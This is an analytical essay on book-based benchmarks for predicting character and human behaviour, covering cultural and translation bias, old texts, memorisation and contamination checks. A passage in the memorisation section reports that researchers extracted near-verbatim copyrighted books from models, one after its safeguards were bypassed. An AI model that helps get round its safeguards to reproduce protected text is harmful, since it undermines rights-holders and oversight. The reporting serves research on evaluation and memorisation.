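Novelists who grew up in the same country may have learned the same ideas about when a loyal friend should speak up, even if they have never read each other. A test built from their books will measure models against those ideas as if they were human nature. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in BehaviorChain, writing that it focuses on "English-language Western literature" and lacks non-Western norms. But in the next paragraph they credit it with works from "diverse cultural and national backgrounds", all of them in English.

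Both statements could be true. Irish, French, Italian and American novels come from four countries with different manners, yet most people would call all of them Western. A few of the books may also come from further away. Chinua Achebe wrote *Things Fall Apart* in English and set it in an Igbo village in what is now Nigeria, so a test limited to English can still include Nigerian conduct. The published statistics don't settle the question because their 536 categories of setting mix places with dates. The most common include "Contemporary", "2010s" and "United States".

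### Language, setting, author and reader

In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested role-playing agents on eight books and labelled each book English or Chinese, according to the language of the text they used. The table shows that these labels provide little information about culture.

| Book | Label | Original language | Author's country | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
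| *Around the World in Eighty Days* | English | French | France | A journey around the world |
| *Dracula* | English | English | Ireland | Transylvania and England |
| *Paradise Lost* | English | English | England | Heaven, Hell and Eden |
| *Solaris* | Chinese | Polish | Poland | A space station |
| *Ball Lightning* | Chinese | Chinese | China | China |

A book's original language doesn't show which country it comes from either. Ooligan Press' *Works in Translation* points out that people in many countries speak French, so a novel translated from French isn't necessarily from France.

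The author's intended readers also matter. A novelist writing for readers at home takes local customs for granted, while one hoping to sell abroad may explain them or choose the ones that interest foreigners. A tester should therefore record the language of the text, the original language, the author's country, the setting and the intended readers in separate columns.

Settings are the hardest to count automatically, because characters talk about places they never visit. *Grounding Characters and Places in Narrative Texts* (Soni, Sihra and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,984 passages from English-language books that mention a specific character and a specific place close together. In 622 of them (31%), the text didn't establish any spatial relation between the two. For example, Phileas Fogg wants to go to Liverpool, but the captain won't take him there. A program that counted place names would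 still put him in Liverpool. Labelling one main setting per book by hand is safer and takes a few days for a thousand books.

The checkers' own culture may also affect which questions they keep. BehaviorChain's checkers had to remove acts that anyone in the character's culture would do by default, but all ten were native English speakers. They might have kept a question about a Japanese character taking off her shoes at the door because the act seemed distinctive to them.

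### How books drop out

Suppose a tester wants to know how Indonesians treat a friend who steals from work. An English-language test can include an Indonesian novelist's answer only if someone wrote the novel, a publisher printed it, another publisher paid for a translation, and the tester could get the text. Each step excludes some books, and the exclusions aren't random.

People with long working days and little schooling seldom write novels, and some societies have passed on their stories mainly by word of mouth. For those who do write, getting published is now easy. According to Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026), authors self-published 477,104 fiction titles in 2025. This figure overstates the number of stories because each format of a book needs its own ISBN.

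Older books are available digitally only if copies survived and someone scanned them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a large collection of Polish print from before 1918, warns that such a collection reflects what institutions chose to scan, which is narrower than what printers produced. The choice of file type can also change the mixture of languages. In *MajinBook* (2025), a catalogue built from an online shadow library, English made up more than 85% of the PDF files but only 48% of the natively digital books that the compilers kept. Keeping natively digital books also favoured recent books and older ones that publishers had reissued.

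Far more books drop out because they are never translated into English. American publishers brought out about 7,600 translated works of fiction and poetry between 2008 and 2022, some 500 a year, according to Publishers Weekly's *The U.S. Translates a Huge Range of Books*. Men wrote 65% of them. The number of new titles was falling before the pandemic, from 666 in 2016 to 609 in 2018, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Plight of Translation in America* (2019). Independent and nonprofit presses published 86% of translations and the five largest publishers only 14%, according to a 2019 finding cited in PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing*. A novel from a small press is probably less likely to appear on a school reading list or get a study guide, which a book needed to enter BehaviorChain.

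Most of the translations people read come from a handful of languages. Ooligan Press lists French, Spanish, German and Japanese as the languages most often translated into English. In Britain, readers bought 3.8 million copies of translated fiction in 2025, up from 2.9 million in 2016, according to The Booker Prizes' *Young, urban and male*. The most popular source languages were Swedish, French and Italian in 2016, and Japanese, French and Russian in 2025. Of the ten bestselling translations in the first half of 2026, the top two were from Swedish, five were from Japanese, and the other three were from Norwegian, French and Russian, according to NielsenIQ's *Universal stories, international voices* (2026). Arabic and Hindi each have hundreds of millions of speakers but appear in none of these lists.

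A tester who can't afford to buy books will probably use Project Gutenberg. Its volunteers choose what to add, mostly from books published at least 95 years ago. Project Gutenberg acknowledges a "predominance of English language novels" and explains that most volunteers have chosen to work on these. Good Claude Hunting's *Finnish Is the Third Most-Represented Language in Project Gutenberg* (2026) counts the catalogue as it stood on 13 April 2026. The page is unsigned, but anyone can repeat the count from Gutenberg's public catalogue file.

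| Language | Texts | Share of 78,243 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62,019 | 79.3% |
| French | 4,106 | 5.2% |
| Finnish | 3,568 | 4.6% |
| German | 2,391 | 3.1% |
| Spanish | 880 | 1.1% |
| Chinese | 436 | 0.6% |

Finnish, with about 5.5 million speakers, comes third because a group of Finnish volunteers has been adding books since 2003. A language's place in the catalogue can therefore depend more on a few enthusiasts than on how many people speak it. The English total also includes translations. Project Gutenberg News' *Project Gutenberg and Languages* (2010) mentions an anthology of French authors and the notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci.

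### What a translation keeps and what it changes

A translator rarely changes what a character does, but a translation can change how polite, angry or evasive the character seems. A model uses such details to predict what the character will do next.

In a hypothetical Japanese novel, the head of a neighbourhood association asks Ms Aoki, a widow, to take over its accounts. She answers *kangaete okimasu* ("I'll think about it"), which Japanese speakers often use as a polite refusal. A week later he comes to her door with the account books anyway. The test question is what she does next.

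- A. She tells him she has thought it over and will do it.
- B. She reminds him sharply that she has already said no.
- C. She serves him tea and talks about her poor eyesight until he takes the books home.
- D. She takes the books and complains to the neighbours.

In the novel she serves him tea, so C is correct. Whether C looks in character depends on the translation of her earlier reply.

| The translator writes | How she seems to an English reader | Most likely choice |
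|---|---|---|
| "I'll think about it." | Undecided | A |
| "I'm sorry, but no." | Direct | B |
| "I'll think about it," she said, and they both knew that she wouldn't. | Firm but indirect | C |

All three versions are defensible. Replacing her phrase with a plain English refusal is domestication, which means fitting a text to the habits of its new readers. Adding the narrator's comment is explicitation, which means spelling out what the original leaves unsaid. She avoids taking on the accounts in every version, but only the last gives an English reader good evidence of how she avoids things. A model that knew the Japanese convention might choose C even from the literal version. That would count in its favour if the tester wanted to simulate people in Japan, but knowing the convention is a different skill from inferring her next act from her history.

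Summarising can undo a careful translation. A model following BehaviorChain's rule against vague expressions might record Ms Aoki's reply as "she declines", which would make her seem as direct as she does in the domesticated version.

Sometimes the act is a choice of words. In a French novel, the most important moment in a scene may be when a woman stops calling a man *vous* and starts calling him *tu*. English has only "you", so the translator has to omit the change, replace it with something like a first name, or explain it. Korean and Japanese verb endings show the speaker's attitude to the listener's rank, so a clerk can insult a manager with a sentence that sounds harmless in English translation.

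Some books go through two translators. Publishers Weekly's *In Europe's Translation Markets, English Dominates, Japanese Grows, AI Disrupts* describes direct translations between smaller languages, such as Slovenian and Bulgarian, as almost non-existent. Publishers often translate from an English version instead, so a Bulgarian test that used Slovenian novels could reflect an English translator's choices as well as a Bulgarian one's.

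The size of these effects on test scores is unknown. A tester could measure them by giving a model the same questions with two published translations of one novel and counting how many answers change. If an answer depends on politeness, someone who can read the novel in its original language should check the evidence before the question goes into the test.

### Old books and old manners

Books that are free to use are mostly old. *Latent Structures of Intertextuality in French Fiction* (2024) uses a collection of out-of-copyright novels that includes almost 3,000 from the 1890s but fewer towards 1950, because French copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death. The collection covers an estimated 40% of the novels published in France in the nineteenth century, including obscure ones. It would be an excellent sample of how characters behave in that century's fiction, but few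 people want to simulate people from that period.

English print from the period is also lopsided. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a collection of 16 billion words from 136,302 documents, none later than 1875. The words "he", "him" and "his" occur 218 million times, compared with 43.7 million for "she" and "her". The collection isn't limited to novels, and men dominated the parliamentary records and scientific writing of the time, so fiction alone may be less unequal. *TimeCapsule* also finds an imperial perspective in the places the documents mention.

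A character's options depend on the period. A governess in an 1870 novel who receives an insulting proposal from her employer's son may leave the next morning without a reference, while a nanny today could save his messages and consult a lawyer. A model that predicted modern conduct for the governess would be marked wrong, which is fair if the question gave the date. Without the date, the model would have to guess the century as well as the action. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that people who train models want recent texts because historical ones can reflect very different cultures, and testers have the same reason to want them.

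BehaviorChain is probably less old-fashioned than a test made entirely from free books, since Li and colleagues also bought e-books and the 2010s are a common setting. But historical fiction is one of its most common genres, and a novel published in 2015 and set in 1850 shows how a 2015 author imagined people behaving in 1850. The tester needs to record both dates, and should also record the date of any translation. A translation has its own copyright, so free versions of foreign classics tend to be old ones, which add the manners of the translator's day to those of the author's.

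### Fairy tales from seven cultures

A folktale collection may cover too few cultures to compare conduct around the world, even though most cultures have folktales. *A Moral- and Event-Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) started from 624 tales on Project Gutenberg, but only 161 had a label for their culture. Of these, 33 were from Norway, 28 from China, 24 from Native Americans, 23 from Sweden, 19 each from Japan and Scotland, and 15 from Ireland. None of the labelled tales were from Africa, India or the Arab world.

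A program identified 4,405 male and 2,125 female characters across the collection. It linked events such as hunting, judging and destroying mostly to men, and events such as baking, combing and weeping mostly to women. To compare cultures, the researchers used Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate modern countries on qualities such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. They found, for example, that tales from countries less tolerant of uncertainty linked women more closely with care and purity, and that women in Chinese and Japanese tales did more of the things typical of female characters.

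These comparisons are weak. Japan scores 92 for avoiding uncertainty and no other country in the sample scores above 50, so the first result depends heavily on 19 Japanese tales. With six country scores and twelve measures of gender bias, there were also 72 possible correlations. About four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers report ten. They gave the Native American tales the scores of the modern United States, one of the most individualistic countries in Hofstede's data, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

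They also had no publication dates, and they analysed every tale in English. They note that translators could have added or removed gender bias. For example, a Victorian translating a Japanese tale for English children might have made the heroine weep more than she did in the original. It is therefore unclear from the study whether a pattern in the Japanese tales came from the originals or from the translators, and a book-based test that uses English translations has the same weakness.

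### Role-play tests in Chinese

Several role-play tests include Chinese texts, but we can learn little about culture from their scores. *FURINA* (2025) tested models in English and Chinese. OpenAI's o3 came first in English with a score of 43.98, and DeepSeek-R1 came first in Chinese with 73.38. The test used a different baseline model for each language, and the stronger English baseline lowered the English scores, so the higher Chinese score isn't evidence that models played roles better in Chinese.

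Rankings within a language are more informative. In Chinese, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.10 and the 235-billion-parameter version scored 59.97. In English, the larger model led 22.77 to 14.80. A developer who chose between them on English results alone might pick the wrong one for Chinese users.

Tang and colleagues scored models on whether they answered questions about facts a character could know at a given point in the story and refused the others. Given only a character profile, GPT-5-mini scored 39.1 on *Solaris* and 32.7 on *Ball Lightning*, both in Chinese, and between 20.5 and 38.1 on the six English texts. The Chinese texts don't seem to have been harder, but two books, only one of them by a Chinese author, are very little evidence.

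*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) is more balanced, with 200 English and 200 Chinese questions for each ability it tests. The questions come from ten English novels and six Chinese ones, so the Chinese half still depends on very few authors.

None of these tests requires a model to predict what a character did next. Such a test could separate the effects of language from those of culture by using Chinese and English novels, each in both languages. If a model did worse on the Chinese novels even in English, the difficulty would lie in the people or the plots. If it did worse on the Chinese version of every novel, the language would be the more likely cause.

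### Reweighting the score

Suppose that 90% of a test's questions come from Western books, and that a model answers 60% of those correctly but only 40% of the rest. Its overall score is

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.58

If just 15% of the people it is supposed to simulate are Western, a fairer score is

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.43

The right weights depend on the purpose. A bank in Osaka that wants simulated customers should give nearly all the weight to Japan, whatever Japan's share of the world's population.

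The corrected score is also less certain. With 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error is about 3 points for the original score of 0.58. It is about 8 points for the corrected score of 0.43, because 100 questions account for 85% of the weight. If those 100 came from about six books, and the correlation between questions from the same book were 0.2, the margin would be about 16 points. The true score could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.59.

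"The rest" is a crude category, too. If all six books were Japanese, the calculation would use Japan to represent Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia. Finer categories would require more books, and a culture with no books can't have a weight.

The tester can calculate how much the missing cultures might matter. Suppose the non-Western books represent cultures with 50% of the people, and the other 35% have no books. The known part of the score is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.29. The missing part could add between 0 and 0.35, so the full score lies between 0.29 and 0.64. It would be more useful to report 0.45, the accuracy for the 65% who are covered, and to name the cultures that have no books.

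### Whether translated classics add real diversity

A defender of English-language tests could point out that three of the eight most popular downloads on Project Gutenberg's (2026) list for May were translations: Augustine's *The City of God* from Latin, *The Count of Monte Cristo* from French and *Crime and Punishment* from Russian. Dostoyevsky wrote about Russians for Russian readers, and English publishers did not shape how Raskolnikov behaves.

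There is a good reason to use *Crime and Punishment*: Raskolnikov comes from a society very unlike the modern United States. A test is better if it includes predicting the acts of such characters from their histories.

Translated books are a poor sample of the world's cultures because publishers and readers choose them for their own reasons. Japanese novels have become popular in English partly because Japan promoted them. The podcaster Alison Fincher told Hybrid's *The Japanese novel boom* that the country spent perhaps two decades paying for translations and promoting "healing fiction", a calming genre that often features cats, libraries and cafés. NielsenIQ's *Crossing borders and languages* (2024) similarly describes recent bestsellers translated from Japanese and treats *Butter*, a novel involving a serial killer, as an anomaly. A tester who relied on these books might conclude that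 Japanese life is calmer than it is. The NielsenIQ article also credits a Netflix adaptation with boosting sales of the Chinese novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

The publishers' influence therefore matters a great deal for a claim of behavioural realism but little for one of character fidelity. To reduce it, a tester could start from bestseller lists and prizes in the country concerned, include untranslated novels, and write the questions in the original language. The independent readers who judge whether each act is believable should live in that country. In Ms Aoki's case, they could also estimate how many people would have understood that she was refusing.

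## Testing whether the model already knows the book

Choosing books from more countries and periods doesn't help if the model has already memorized how they end. In *Les Misérables*, for example, a court is about to convict an innocent man in Jean Valjean's place. A model can predict what Valjean does by inferring it from his history or by recalling the plot, and it gets the same score either way.

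Contamination is the presence of test material, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. Study guides, encyclopaedia articles, reviews and school essays all describe what a novel's characters did, often more plainly than the author does, so a model may know the plot even if the book's text was never in its training data. This is harmless if the tester claims only character fidelity. But the owner of a digital twin needs predictions about someone whose future nobody has summarised, and remembering what Valjean did doesn't show that a model can make them.

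### How much of a novel a model can remember

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 571 works of fiction in *Speak, Memory*. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one name, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers tried the same task using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter novel and 57% from *1984*.

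GPT-4 scored much lower on most books. It averaged 24.4% on novels from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only about 3% on bestsellers, romances and crime novels, and 1.7% on a collection of novels by Black authors. Its accuracy rose with the number of web pages that quoted a book. For books still in copyright, those pages included the study sites Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts.

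Chang and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4's familiarity with a book helped it with other tasks. When it dated a book from a 250-word passage, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. The researchers found no reliable difference when it estimated how much time passed within a passage. Predicting what a character did next can resemble either task. Any plot summary includes Valjean's confession, but few would mention Gatsby examining the broken string of a telephone book.

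Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave 14 models short extracts from 200 books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. It could produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average accuracy on BehaviorChain.

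Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books from memory. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues simply asked two of them to continue the first Harry Potter novel from its opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Two other models declined such requests, but one of them reproduced almost all of four books after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. A model that refuses to recite a book may therefore still know it.

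A model's failure to recite a book exactly doesn't show that it doesn't know the book. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. Larger models generally remembered more. Checking for near-verbatim recall is still too strict for a book-based test, because a model that couldn't quote a line of the novel might still know that Gatsby is shot in his swimming pool.

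### Why models did better on older books

Li and colleagues attributed the models' better results on BehaviorChain's older books to training data, and proposed using books published in 2024 as a harder set.

Those books were a reasonable choice for the models of 2023 and 2024. Developers have since trained new models on more recent text, which may include the same books along with two years of reviews and discussion. A 2024 book also needs a study guide before it can enter BehaviorChain, but guides can appear quickly. In 2024, Xu and colleagues already had one for *A Calamity of Souls*, a novel published that year. A set of recent books is safe only for models whose training data end before the books came out, so the tester has to look up each model's cutoff date and keep replacing the books.

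The trend may also reflect the books' fame more than their age. GPT-4 knew science fiction and fantasy from 1928 onwards about as well as it knew the classics, but it knew other modern fiction far less well. Old books that still have study guides are usually ones people never stopped reading, so the oldest books in BehaviorChain are probably also the most discussed. If so, an obscure old novel could be a safer choice than a recent bestseller.

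Other explanations don't involve memory. Characters in older books may be more conventional. ChatGPT-4o wrote the distractors in modern English, even for scenes that might be set in 1850, so the author's version could stand out as the only option that suits the period. The mix of books could also matter, because models did better on real people than on fictional ones, and Li and colleagues don't report how many biographies fall in each period.

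A tester could separate memory from these explanations by comparing two models, one trained before 2025 and one after, on novels from 2015 and novels from 2025. Both models could have learned the 2015 plots, but only the newer one could have learned the 2025 plots. If the newer model is simply better at understanding people, it should do better than the older one on both sets. If its advantage is much larger on the 2025 novels, the difference is probably due to recall.

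### Defences and their weaknesses

The usual defence is to replace the names, as Xu and colleagues did in LifeChoice by substituting placeholders for characters and places. But a former convict who has become a mayor under a false identity is as easy to recognise without his name as Franklin with his kite. The name-guessing experiment shows how little a model needs, since the passages from *Alice* contained only one name and the researchers had hidden it. Removing more detail makes a scene harder to recognise, but it may also remove the evidence for what the character will do.

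*OWL* (2025) tested whether models could recognize books from passages with characters' names, passages with the names hidden, and passages that never had any. Models did well on famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men* but scored near zero on less prominent works. Replacing names is therefore least effective for famous books, which models are most likely to recognize.

Xu and colleagues also left out non-fiction and the most popular novels. To find a cut-off, they compared GPT-4's accuracy on books with different numbers of reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site. Accuracy was clearly higher on books with more than 5,000 reviews. On the rest, it was about the same as on thirty books published too recently for GPT-4 to have been trained on them. The check is sensible but small, because thirty books with just under four decisions each provide only about 110 questions. The margin of error is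 therefore about nine points either way, so a moderate amount of recall could go unnoticed.

Douban reviews are also an imperfect measure of a model's familiarity with a book, because a book can be widely taught in America and have few reviews in China. The filter doesn't seem to have been strict, since the paper's examples include Jean Valjean and Michael Corleone, the hero of *The Godfather*. Leaving out non-fiction creates a separate problem, because it removes the only people whose actions a tester can check against other records.

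The LifeChoice experiment with forty characters is better evidence against recall. When GPT-4 had only the early part of the story, its accuracy was close to chance for most of them, which wouldn't have happened if it had remembered their decisions.

Testers can also withhold the title, which has the same weakness as replacing names, or exclude whole works from their training data, as Gao and colleagues did with 28 of the works in ACTOR. Excluding works prevents a model from learning the answers from ACTOR's training examples. But the underlying Qwen model had already learned from a vast amount of other text, and if that included *Persuasion*, Gao and colleagues could not remove it.

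New and unpublished stories are the strongest defence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, used twenty English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They didn't assume that these were unknown, but put five checks to each of the six models in their study:

1. Show the first 300 words and ask the model to identify the work.
2. Hide a character's name in a 50-word passage and ask for the name.
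3. Show 60 words and ask for the exact words that follow.
4. Give the title and the situation at the start, and ask for the ending.
5. Give the title, author and place of publication, and ask what the model knows about the story.

They reviewed every suspicious answer by hand and found that none came from memory. Some arose because the hidden name was common, and others because the scripts repeat the same headings at each scene. They replaced one story because any model could guess its names.

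Unpublished stories stop being useful as tests once they circulate, so the tester can't release the questions for others to check. Unpublished stories may also be worse than published ones, or different in kind. Writers of recent fiction may have used language models, so a model could predict a character well because a similar model had decided what the character did.

### Changing the plot

A tester can change the situation so that the original act no longer makes sense, which should make a remembered answer wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applies this idea to classic social experiments, which models also know from their training data. Its benchmark, SILICA, tests twelve fairly small open-weight models on five experiments.

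One of the experiments is the ultimatum game. The first player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People still often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting. A player who understood the new rules would reject any offer under 40, while one repeating the published result would start accepting at about 33.

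Each model responded to a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. A fixed series was necessary because the two explanations predict different answers only between about 30 and 40 points, and most models never offered an amount in that range when they made the offers themselves. Only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting where the new rules required. Another rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the familiar human threshold. A third model accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even when that meant taking 10 points instead of 40.

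The third model shows a risk of testing with altered plots. Suppose a tester rewrites the Valjean question so that the prosecutor has already dropped the charge and released the innocent man. A model that still sends Valjean to court to confess may be reproducing Hugo's plot from memory, but it may also have missed the change. To tell which, the tester can make similar changes to scenes from unpublished stories. If the model responds correctly to the changes there but not in *Les Misérables*, it is probably relying on memory.

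Altering a novel is harder than altering a game like the ultimatum game, because a novel has no rules that determine the best response. Once the charge is gone, Hugo's text no longer supplies the correct answer, so the tester needs readers to say which options still make sense and should keep only the changes on which they agree.

SILICA also shows that a tester can easily mistake the effect of option order for memory. In another experiment, groups of 24 simulated players had to agree on a name for something, and with several models the players agreed from the first exchange. Bin Tareaf at first took this for recall of the published experiment, but every player had seen the ten possible names in the same order. When each player got its own order, most of the groups still agreed, but only after 75 to 250 exchanges. Someone testing a model with multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options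 and check for leaks before concluding that it knows the book.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers didn't predict how they behaved. This might not hold for larger models, but it matters for book-based tests because the most obvious check for contamination is to ask the model to name the book.

### A test procedure

Asking for the name of the book is still worthwhile if the tester combines it with other evidence. The procedure has five steps:

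1. Give the model the anonymised question exactly as it appears in the test, in a separate conversation, and ask which book or person it comes from. Repeat this several times and allow "I don't know" as an answer.
2. Count the question as recognised if the model ever names the right book or person. Do this separately for each model, since they know different books.
3. Compare accuracy on recognised and unrecognised questions.
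4. Run both groups again without the profile or the history.
5. Have people who haven't read the books answer a sample from each group, with the full history.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Questions | Number | Model, full history | Model, no history | New readers, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 400 | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Not recognised | 600 | 58% | 40% | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 68% | 52% | 78% |

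The model scores 68% overall but only 58% on people it can't identify. The 58% figure is more relevant to a digital twin of a private individual.

Recall can explain only about 20 of the 26 points between the two groups. People who had read none of the books also scored six points higher on the recognised questions, so those questions are somewhat easier. The run without history also suggests recall, because the model still answers 70% of the recognised questions correctly when it is given nothing about the person's past.

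Even 58% may be too high, because a model can remember a plot without being able to name the book. To check for this, the tester can remove the answer options and ask the model what happens next. If it supplies a detail that isn't in the question, such as the name of the town where the trial takes place, it knows the book and the question belongs in the first group.

### When the book is new but the story is familiar

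Zhang and colleagues kept some scripts whose endings a model could predict, because the endings followed genre conventions. They attributed these predictions to convention rather than memory, which was reasonable for a study of what models remember but is a problem for measuring behavioural realism. If the heroine of an unpublished romance refuses the first proposal, a model can predict this without knowing anything about how women respond to proposals, because it has learned from the same romances as the author.

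Stories can influence a model's answers well beyond the books they come from. *Speak, Memory* found that when GPT-4 gave a wrong name, it was about four times as likely to choose one associated with books it knew well as one associated with books it hardly knew. But the experiment tested names, and characters' behavior might not carry over in the same way.

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, make the much broader claim that models absorb roles such as the hero and the underdog, along with the pattern of rising tension and resolution, and that these shape their responses in ordinary conversations. Their paper reviews earlier studies, with no new experiments, and some of the evidence has other explanations. For example, they cite a finding that the more villainous a character is, the less faithfully models play it. They attribute this to the many good-hearted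 people in the stories models learn from, but the researchers who found it mainly blamed safety training. Rigby and colleagues concede that developers' later training changes models so much that it is hard to trace any particular habit to stories.

*ANIMASK* provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues stopped each of forty stories a little over halfway through, had each of six models play all the main characters from there, and compared the results with what the author wrote. The continuations were flatter and less eventful than the originals. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, because models that had simply learned to behave like people in stories should have produced dramatic continuations. While 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict, only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a man offers a secretary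 a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original and they are engaged two years later, but she never answers him in any of the six models' continuations.

The researchers also removed the persona at 3,846 decisions, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories. About three times in four, the model still did something the persona allowed. The persona both fitted the character's action and changed how forceful it was in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are a minimum because the earlier events in each story still reflected the persona. When the model acted differently with and without the persona, it was usually more cautious without it.

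Another language model made these judgments, and the models that ran the rest of the story may have made it duller. But the results suggest that a model may also score well on a book-based test because the character did what the model would have done without a persona. A tester can measure how often this happens by running each question without the persona, which takes little compute.

The circularity remains even though these models are cautious, because a multiple-choice test only requires a model to pick which of four acts the author chose. Knowing what usually happens in novels helps with that, even if the model would behave quite differently when playing the character. The same model could therefore score well on BehaviorChain and still produce a secretary who never makes up her mind.

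A tester can check for the influence of literary convention by asking each question about a new story twice, describing it once as a scene from a novel and once as something that happened to a real person. Suppose a model predicts that Agnes Rudd will confront the chairman when she is described as a character, but quietly cover the loss when she is described as real. The model has then learned to predict characters and real people differently, but scoring against the novel rewards only the first answer. If the model gives the same answer both times, it may be right about people, or it may be wrongly predicting that real people behave like characters. The tester needs records of what real bookkeepers did to find out which.

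## Comparing book-based scores with records of real behaviour

To find out whether a model that predicts what Agnes Rudd does can also predict what real bookkeepers do, a tester needs records of bookkeepers who discovered that a friend was stealing. No such records seem to be available. But researchers have tested models on what people did on a video app, in surveys and in economic games. These tests allow a first check on the criterion validity of book-based tests, meaning whether models that score well on them also predict real behaviour well.

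### Three months on a video app

OmniBehavior, the benchmark in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, comes from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The researchers grouped users by age, gender, activity and interests, and took the most typical user from each of 200 groups. From September to November 2025, these 200 people produced 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds, including likes, comments, purchases and messages to customer service. A model receives a user's profile, their history and a description of a video, advertisement or product, then predicts how the user responded.

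The overall score averages six scores of three kinds. For yes-or-no acts, such as liking a video, the researchers used F1, which is high only if a model predicts most of the likes that happened and few that didn't. For viewing time they measured the error relative to the video's length, and for messages they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the result. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, at 44.55. Three engineering graduates, working on a sample of the tasks with a searchable version of the same information, averaged 56.11. They were far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on messages (74.63 to 57.21) but only slightly ahead on viewing time (68.83 to 64.19).

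OmniBehavior does test how well models predict individuals. When the researchers removed a user's history, the F1 score of the model Qwen3-235B fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Giving it another user's history instead didn't help.

The logs also contain something like plots. One user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, watched related videos and a live stream, and bought something 12 days later. The researchers examined 180 purchases and similar acts, and concluded that over 60% drew on cues from more than three days before. But they had Claude look for the path to each act in hindsight, as a biographer would, and then checked its answers by hand. Some of the cues may therefore have had no influence on what the user did.

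### How groups of people answer

The closest match for behavioural realism is a test of how a population divides between options. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets covering moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questions and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. Given a description of a group, a model predicts what share of its members chose each answer.

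The score depends on how many answers would have to change for the prediction to match the real shares. An exact match scores 100, and a prediction no better than an equal split between the options scores 0. Suppose again that 40% of real bookkeepers would cover the loss, 35% would confront the friend, 15% would resign and 10% would read out the figures. An equal split is 25 percentage points away from this. A model that predicted 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% would be 10 points away and would score 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60. A model that had everyone cover the loss would be 60 points away and would score −140. (The researchers actually divide by the average distance across a dataset, since the formula fails when people really do split equally.)

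Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score at release, 40.80, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. No newer run seems to have been published, so these results cover models from 2025 and earlier. The models predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but made predictions worse where people are most divided.

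More capable models haven't necessarily overcome this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and human results in 15 social-science studies. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B, misjudged the size of experimental effects by 0.80 standard deviations on average, while three frontier models were off by 1.25 to 3.90. In one study, all three gave the same answer every time within each experimental condition. Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour, came closer to the human spread of answers than any of them.

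A perfect score on SimBench is probably unattainable, because even a second sample of people would differ from the first. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses a more practical scale, on which 100 means the simulation is about as close to the human results as another human sample of the same size would usually be. A tester with enough participants can estimate the usual distance between human samples by comparing two random halves of the group.

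### People who answer twice

Park and colleagues compared the accuracy of their simulations of 1,052 Americans with how consistently those people repeated their own answers. The best simulation matched 72.8% of the answers, and the people themselves matched 79.5% when asked again, so the simulation scored 92% of the human figure. But always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3%, which is 75% of the human figure. The simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between that simple method and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

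By coincidence, 92% is also how often student readers picked a character's decision in LifeChoice. It would be easy to conclude that characters are more predictable than real people, since the readers' 92% is well above the 79.5% at which people agree with themselves. The two figures measure different things:

- The readers predicted somebody else's choice, while Park's participants answered for themselves a second time.
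- LifeChoice includes only decisions that earlier chapters explain. A survey includes questions on which people have no firm view.
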